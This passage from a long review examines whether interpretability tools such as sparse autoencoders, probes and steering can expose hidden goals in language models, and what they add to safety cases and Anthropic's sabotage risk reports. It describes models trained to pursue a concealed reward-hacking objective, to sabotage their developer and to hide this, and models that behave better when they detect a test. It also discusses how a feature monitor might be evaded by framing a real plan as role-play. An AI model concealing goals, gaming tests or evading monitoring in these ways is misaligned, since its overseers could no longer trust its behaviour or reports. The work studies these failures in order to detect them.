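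Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had not shown. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, most features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing networks also found that autoencoders did better on trained networks than on random ones. Together, these results indicate that trained networks contain more structure, but the usual score is poor at detecting it in large language models.

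### Simple probes do better

A practical test avoids the question of which features are real and asks whether they help with a task. One such task is probing. A linear probe estimates the probability that an input has some property directly from the network's activity:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

A linear probe's weights $w$ come from labelled examples, and the direction of $w$ is called a concept activation vector. Researchers can also train a probe on a few sparse autoencoder features instead of on $x$. If those features match the concepts the model uses, this probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, which should help when data are scarce or the inputs change.

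Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, once from five ordinary kinds and once with autoencoder probes added to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and adding the option made overall performance slightly worse. It also gave no average advantage when data were scarce or unbalanced. Autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and often when the inputs changed.

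One feature shows why changed inputs caused problems. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, which only new data could reveal. Another feature detected text about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

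These results contradicted an earlier Anthropic study that had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. That study used one dataset and took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic approach, autoencoder probes won 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information across the text, which suggests that most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing against weak ordinary probes.

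The two lead researchers' own findings had also become less favourable since an earlier post, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative".

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets that included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC above 0.999. Probes with about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe lost accuracy when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

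The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because all the questions in the dataset were harmless. The team removed this clue and others like it, which probably also helped the ordinary probe and so made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar clue in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed it too.

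Both groups doubted that probing was a decisive test. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a small advantage, and "harmful intent" may not correspond to a few simple concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a study in which a modified autoencoder probe beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, though the ordinary probes used only one token. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour.

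### Four teams look for a hidden objective

The best-known success for sparse autoencoders came from an investigation of that kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judgements to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on documents they had written about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws.

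The model also began to exploit the other five flaws and new ones that appeared only in its prompt. This suggested it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour. Further training made it conceal this tendency when questioned. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause and list more than 90% of the flaws.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
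|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Prefilled answers and sparse autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Team 3 started some answers with a fake private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes completed the note with references to reward models. The team first found the planted documents by chance, through an invented name that appeared in two places, but it was about to search for the right keywords anyway.

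All three successful teams found the planted documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in one part of the training data. Team 3 had access to the model's weights but never used them, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data. The teams also differed in size and experience, and there was only one team per condition, so the hours can't show how much each tool helped.

Team 1's time of 1.5 hours should be read with particular caution because it is the fastest individual result from a larger group. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with autoencoders, but one member found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. The organisers then made that person Team 1 and put those who had not seen the solution in Team 2, which needed 31 researcher-hours.

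A later comparison further weakened the case for the autoencoder. The Team 1 researcher had given the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. Marks and colleagues used the same sentence as a query for a small search model, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. A planted document came 20th, so a reader going down the list would soon have found it. The search did not use the audited model, and the autoencoder may likewise have detected only that the sentence was about AI behaviour.

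Other comparisons favoured the autoencoder. When the researchers started from examples of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the search usually failed but the relevant features were often active. Two features about reward-model flaws were active in more than 90% of ordinary conversations, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is better evidence that the features reflected something inside the model, because nothing in those conversations mentioned reward models. However, the researchers already knew the secret when they ran these comparisons, and a team that didn't might not have looked there.

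### Steering as an intervention test

Finding an active feature doesn't show that it affects the model's answers. Templeton and colleagues treat these as separate claims. The first is that the named idea is present whenever the feature is active, and the second is that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a matching way. Steering tests the second claim by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's direction to the model's activity while it produces an answer:

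$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

A concept activation vector score predicts how a model's output would respond to a very small change in its activations along a given direction. In steering, researchers make a change along that direction and measure the effect. Templeton and colleagues found that changing features for deception, bias and other risks affected the model's output.

A successful result still doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature. Suppose a later layer computes $\max(0, a - 5)$ from a feature's activity $a$, which never exceeds 2 on real inputs. The feature has no effect in normal use. Adding 10 to an activity of 2 would give 12 and raise the later layer's output from 0 to 7, which would look like strong evidence of influence. Setting the feature to zero on ordinary inputs would avoid this mistake, because the output would stay the same.

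A successful steering test may also leave a direction's name in doubt. If a direction in a retinal model combines microaneurysms and bleeding, steering along it could raise the disease grade whether the researcher had named it after one or the other. Other directions might raise the grade equally well, so the test doesn't show that this direction is the only route to the model's answer.

When Marks and colleagues steered their model, the features for reward-model flaws had large effects on the odd behaviour, but strengthening a feature often made the behaviour less likely instead of more likely. They could not explain this. They could still find the right features by ignoring the sign of the effect and using a large $\alpha$, but they were unsure whether those settings would work on another model.

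### Repeating the audit on other models

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, to rebuild the model with the hidden objective. They used the original documents but a simpler training method. The new model also exploited flaws that they had left out of the second stage of training, and it hid its objective when questioned.

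The methods for exposing the objective replicated less well. In the original study, asking the model to continue a plain text about "the assistant" revealed the flaws in 11.4% of attempts, and having it write the user's side of a conversation did so in 1.2%. On the new model, both methods almost always failed. The training against disclosure may have been more effective this time.

A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result, although its makers had trained it on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. One of the 20 most active features at the assistant's marker also responded when the model exploited a flaw and when it processed the planted documents. But in the ordinary model, that feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual description could easily have ignored it. No team in the study searched for the objective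 without already knowing it, so the study can't show whether the feature would have helped such a team.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on a much larger scale. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

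| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty made the investigator less successful. Some other internal tools helped. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing.

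*AuditBench* was a harder setting for autoencoders than the 2025 game. The investigator had no training data to search, and planted documents had been the key to all three successes in that game. The autoencoder tool also reported features from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, whereas the Team 1 researcher could try any sentence. *AuditBench* found that the investigator sometimes ignored or misunderstood useful evidence from a tool, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same tool. The autoencoders' failure to help this investigator therefore doesn't show that their features lacked the information.

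Audits of newer models have also succeeded without looking inside them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which versions were saboteurs had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Evidence against the other two appeared in individual transcripts but was lost when the agent combined them. None of the saboteurs was trained to hide its sabotage, so this was an easier task than finding the concealed objective in the 2025 game.

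## 2022 to 2026: explanations as evidence in safety cases

An audit can show that something is wrong with a model by uncovering a hidden objective, but a developer who wants to release a model has to argue that nothing is dangerously wrong with it. A safety case sets out that argument so that others can check it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries now use them too, including healthcare and the car industry.

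A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, the claim might be that a skin cancer network doesn't rely on surgical ink, and the evidence might be that the network gave the same scores to photographs of the same lesions with and without ink. The argument would be that only the ink differed, so a network that relied on it would have changed its scores. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim or its support a defeater. One defeater would be that all the ink in the photographs was violet, while the clinic that wants the network uses black. A good safety case lists such doubts and either answers them or says that they remain open.

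### Taking a patient off a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) works out part of a safety case for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready within the next hour to have a breathing tube removed. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while leaving it in too long risks complications such as pneumonia. The safety case's top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, which is to give a timely prediction of readiness.

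The researchers compared several kinds of model on the MIMIC-III records. They chose a convolutional network because it reached an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, and they relied on separate methods to explain it. These explanations support three of the subclaims under the safety case's top-level claim.

One claim is that the training process respects the safety requirement. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and Jia and colleagues worried that such cases would teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them was right to keep the tube in. The researchers then used influence functions to estimate how each training patient $z$ had affected the other network's mistake:

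$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the error on one patient, the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would worsen the test prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed removals, and the researchers left all such patients out of the final training data.

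This evidence comes from a single test patient, and a patient on whom the other network was right might have supported the opposite conclusion. Leaving out the failed removals also discards examples of the mistake the system should prevent. Another option would have been to keep those patients and label them as not ready.

The next claim is that the predictions rest on valid clinical factors. To support it, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares the network's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input. They set every measurement in the reference input to its minimum. On average across the dataset, the most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking agreed with clinicians' opinions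 and largely matched a published checklist for weaning.

Agreement with medical knowledge is weak support on its own, as the melanoma concept vectors showed. The safety argument includes two general reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, one of which is that it can handle scores that have levelled off, but no test of the method's faithfulness on this network.

Another defeater applies even if the ranking is perfectly faithful. Doctors choose the ventilator's mode and control sedation and oxygen. A doctor who plans to remove the tube will often reduce sedation and switch to a mode that lets the patient breathe unaided. If the training labels record when doctors removed tubes, the network may have learned to recognise that a doctor has already decided to remove the tube. It would then be of little use to a doctor who is still undecided, yet its most important inputs would look just as sensible. As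 with the asthma rule, the pattern may reflect existing care.

The remaining claim is robustness, meaning that small changes in the inputs don't reverse the prediction. For a 78-year-old woman, the network's prediction was to keep her on the ventilator. Jia and colleagues used software to search for altered versions of her record that would reverse it. The software found three, and those closest to her actual record changed five of the 25 inputs. They concluded that the prediction was robust for her, but that one patient can't establish robustness in general. Even for her the result is incomplete, because finding a change to five inputs doesn't prove that changing four wouldn't be enough.

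All three altered records included a successful breathing trial and a different ventilator mode. A successful trial is a legitimate sign of readiness, but doctors also arrange trials when they are considering removal, so this result can't show what the network has learned.

### Why explanations were not enough

Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. They left several parts of their argument unfinished, including data quality and software correctness, and noted that clinical trials will often be necessary as well.

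They give two reasons that apply beyond this model. Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, so two studies can rank the same methods differently. Explanations also describe only what a model does, so someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge whether it should do that. They add that developers should produce new explanations after each model update, because an old explanation may not describe the new version.

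Habli also worked on the 2026 paper, in which Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI on related grounds. They object that many of these cases treat a system as safe because the developer can't find problems with it at deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

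The objection matters for interpretability because a search of a model's internals that finds nothing is this kind of evidence. Such a search can still be useful, as tests are for aircraft makers, but its value depends on how likely it was to find a fault and on what the developer did earlier to prevent one.

### A proposal to monitor a model's features

Roger Grosse made an early proposal for using interpretability this way in the 2024 post "Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components", on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. ASL-4 is a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy that none of its models had reached at the time. The interpretability sketch is about what evidence would show that a hypothetical model capable of sabotaging the company that runs it won't do so.

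The developer would use a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to find "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and would monitor these features whenever the model was in use. If they activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. To check the method, one team would build models with planted faults designed to escape detection, and another team would try to catch them.

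The central claim is that the model can't carry out sabotage or undermine oversight without triggering this monitoring. This assumes that a model could not learn to disguise its internal activity without practice. The sketch calls the alternative implausible but adds that the assumption "will require justification in an actual safety case".

Several objections appear in *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong. One concerns inferring the central claim from the experiments. Suppose that switching off feature A stops the sabotage in every planted model. This shows that those models needed A, but a new model might commit sabotage through feature B, a combination of features, or something the autoencoder failed to capture. The safety case needs a claim about every route to sabotage, and the experiments cover only the routes that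 the planted models took.

The small number of planted models makes this worse. The sketch had three, and one commenter's rough guess was that monitoring that caught all three would still have roughly a one in three chance of failing completely in real use. Three successes would be weak evidence even if the planted faults were a random sample of possible faults, because a method that misses 63% of faults would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The sample is not random, because researchers can build only faults that they have thought of.

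Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find the features. An autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and a feature for seriously harmful intent should almost never occur in ordinary use. The developer could train the autoencoder on transcripts of harmful behaviour, instruct the model to behave badly, or take features from a version without safety training. Each option assumes that the feature will respond the same way when the model acts harmfully unprompted. Such an assumption can fail, as it did when the "living room" feature did not activate on the phrase in French.

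A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding these features was an open problem. It suggested checking for combinations of features, such as a harmful-intent feature being active while no feature attributes the thought to a fictional character. This would reduce false alarms from models writing novels, but a harmful model could evade detection if it could pursue a real plan while representing itself as playing a part.

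False alarms are a serious problem because the monitoring runs constantly. If people hold a billion harmless conversations with a model and the company tolerates five false alarms, the feature can be wrongly active in at most one in 200 million of them. If the company instead loosened the rule and reviewed each alarm, the safety case would also need evidence that reviewers can recognise sabotage and stop it before it does harm.

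One commenter in the LessWrong discussion also gave the proposal a qualified defence. If researchers found, with very little tuning, a feature that was necessary for sabotage in every one of a diverse and realistic set of planted models, the commenter would be over 80% confident that monitoring would catch any particular attempt. That would reduce the risk at least fivefold if the company responded properly. But the commenter thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature. The post itself stated that none of its sketches fully succeeded.

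### What interpretability contributed to Anthropic's reports

A year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which is close to a full safety case for models already in use. They called it a "risk report" because it estimates the existing risk instead of arguing that the risk is below a level set in advance. They concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible.

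Interpretability contributed almost nothing to that conclusion. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) states that it did not use tools based on the model's internals "in any significant way". The case was based on the model's limited abilities, tests of its behaviour, monitoring, and experience with earlier models. Anthropic hoped to use interpretability in later assessments, especially to guard against models that deliberately undermine their tests.

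Anthropic's pilot report used planted faults to support its auditing methods, including the hidden objective that three of four teams had found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the overall risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overstating this evidence. METR found it unsurprising that auditors caught such broad and easily triggered faults, especially when they had the training data. It wrote that the trials provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch much subtler or rarer faults.

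Interpretability played a larger part in assessing a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a long section on investigations of the model's internals. In one set of experiments, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, then repeated scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

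Interpretability found a problem here, although the problem lay partly in the test. A score of 0% had looked reassuring, but the intervention showed that it could depend on the model's awareness of being tested. The review also describes the model as faking good behaviour to pass the audit, which is harder to establish because steering can disturb other parts of a model's processing. A useful control would shift the model's activity by the same amount in unrelated directions. If misbehaviour rose just as much, test awareness would not explain the increase.

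By February 2026, interpretability had become part of the safety argument. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, the company ran most of its important behavioural tests both with and without steering to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model, which Anthropic gives as one reason to think that the model could not have hidden dangerous goals.

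Anthropic thought its investigation would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a wide variety of situations. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch goals that appear only in particular situations it had not studied. Anthropic compared interpretability to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is lying, and relied on several kinds of evidence together.

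This is a more careful use of interpretability than the COVID-Net audit, but the estimate that the investigation would "likely" have caught a broad goal is a judgement, not based on a measured detection rate. The planted-fault exercises that the report cites can't provide that rate, because they mostly tested whole audits or behavioural methods, on weaker models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, extends the assessment to the company's other models and to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Its section on sabotage uses exploratory interpretability investigations to support the same claim, that the model could not have undermined the assessment.

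In March 2026, METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and that the assessment, including the interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. However, it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model would be very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. These positions are consistent because an assessment can find no evidence of such goals even if the model has them.

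METR's main doubt was that the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incident. It asked for a deeper investigation of test awareness, an area where interpretability had already produced a useful result.

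None of these reports depends on interpretability alone. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the usual division into separate arguments about capability, alignment and control as inadequate for current models. The pilot instead combined partial evidence of each kind and examined nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. Combining evidence reduces the harm if the interpretability evidence is wrong. The approach may not work for much stronger models, because the reports rely heavily on the models' limited ability to plan and to hide what they are doing. The UK government's AI Security Institute says full safety cases for significantly more advanced models are not yet possible.

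### How much a clean result is worth

An outside commentator wrote in *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* that the evidence in such reports is fuzzy and that combining it is a matter of updating probabilities, not of strict logic. A simple calculation shows what this means for a search that finds nothing. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault. An interpretability investigation detects 60% of such faults and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. If $d$ is the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

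$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,(1-d)}{0.05\,(1-d) + 0.95\,(1-a)}$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a fault, and the investigation misses 20 of them. It clears 855 of the 950 sound models. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 2.3% (20 in 875).

Now suppose that the 60% came from faults that researchers had planted, and that the investigation catches only 20% of faults that arise naturally.

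| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

With the lower detection rate, a clean result hardly changes the original 5%, while an alarm still nearly doubles it. More importantly, researchers can follow up an alarm by changing the suspected feature, searching the training data or testing the behaviour directly. If they confirm the fault, the reliability of the first method no longer matters much. A clean result gives them nothing comparable to check, so its value depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

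In clinical machine learning, too, explanations have given people reasons both to investigate a model further and to stop investigating. Implausible microbes in the cancer models were a reason to examine the raw data, which then showed the error independently of the explanation. For COVID-Net's developers, heat maps that highlighted areas inside the lungs were a reason to stop looking for errors.

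Detection rates are hard to estimate even for planted faults. In one exercise that Anthropic cites, an automated audit of behaviour caught seven out of ten planted quirks. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With the same 5% starting risk and 10% false alarm rate, a clean result would leave a risk of 0.4% to 3.7%. This range reflects only the small number of trials, not the possibility that natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

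False alarms can be difficult to measure too. In another exercise, a brief manual review found highly concerning behaviour in all four models with planted faults and, to a lesser degree, concerning behaviour in all four supposedly normal comparison models. Anthropic attributes the latter to how it had trained the comparison models. When an auditor sees something worrying in every model, they have to decide how serious the behaviour must be to flag a model, and the detection rate depends on that threshold.

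A second method helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the first example, a second investigation with the same detection and false alarm rates, but independent errors, would lower the risk from 2.3% to about 1%. But two methods that study the model on the same prompts will both miss a goal that is active only on other prompts. If the second method misses every fault that the first one missed, its clean result adds almost no evidence. Steering against test awareness is valuable because it is meant to remove a cause of failure that many behavioural tests share.

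### Is medicine a fair comparison?

Frontier developers can run tests that many medical researchers could not, so the failure of many medical explanations does not necessarily mean that interpretability will fail for frontier models. The team that tested surgical ink on a commercial skin cancer network, for example, had no access to its training data. A frontier developer has its model's weights, training data and earlier versions. It can suppress a feature, rerun a conversation and measure the change in the model's behaviour.

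Developers can also plant a fault and see whether their methods find it. Medical researchers have done this with hospital tags and artificial marks, but most published medical heat maps had no such test. If Anthropic or others measured detection rates on many planted faults of different kinds, their evidence could be much stronger than that from a typical medical explanation.

The strength of an explanation as evidence also depends on the kind of claim it supports. Many medical explanations failed when they identified a particular patch of lung or ranked two closely related blood tests. A developer may only need to know whether a model has a broad tendency to deceive, and several features could reveal that even if none of them reappeared under another random seed. But a safety case often needs a claim about every situation in which people will use the model. Although a correct map of what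 a network uses for one patient can be useful, a correct account of one conversation provides little evidence about millions of others.

Medicine has a clear advantage in independent testing. Three outside groups tested the Wuhan rule for predicting COVID-19 deaths on their own patients and published the results within a year. Outside researchers have rebuilt the hidden-objective model with public weights, but they can't repeat an investigation of Opus 4.6's internals unless Anthropic gives them access.

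Outside review can help correct a developer's claims, but it is not the same as collecting new evidence. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report, internal documents, and written and spoken answers to its questions. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown.

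Medical models also don't change their behaviour because someone is testing them. A chest X-ray network may rely on a hospital's label, but it cannot detect that a researcher has covered the label to test it. A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a result that replicates consistently in the laboratory may not hold in ordinary use. Retraining the model and repeating the test would not expose this, because each new version might detect the test too.

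Clinical and frontier models also differ in the feedback available after release. Hospitals can eventually compare predictions with patient outcomes, although treatment can distort the comparison. The closest thing a frontier model has to an external test is public use, and weeks of it gave METR similar reassurance about Opus 4.6. Public use is good evidence against frequent misbehaviour but much weaker evidence against a rare act of sabotage, especially if the model would wait for an unusual opportunity or nobody would notice the damage.

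Frequent updates also make the evidence go out of date sooner. Anthropic extended the pilot's conclusions to Claude Opus 4.1, which is closely related to Opus 4, but not to Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to be reassuring. METR, which had seen private information about the changes, thought they might be too large for strong reassurance. A hospital must also decide whether earlier evidence still applies when a supplier retrains its X-ray network, but it can test the new version on stored images from its own patients, whose diagnoses it already knows. AI developers have no comparable collection of confirmed, naturally occurring hidden goals on which to test their interpretability methods.
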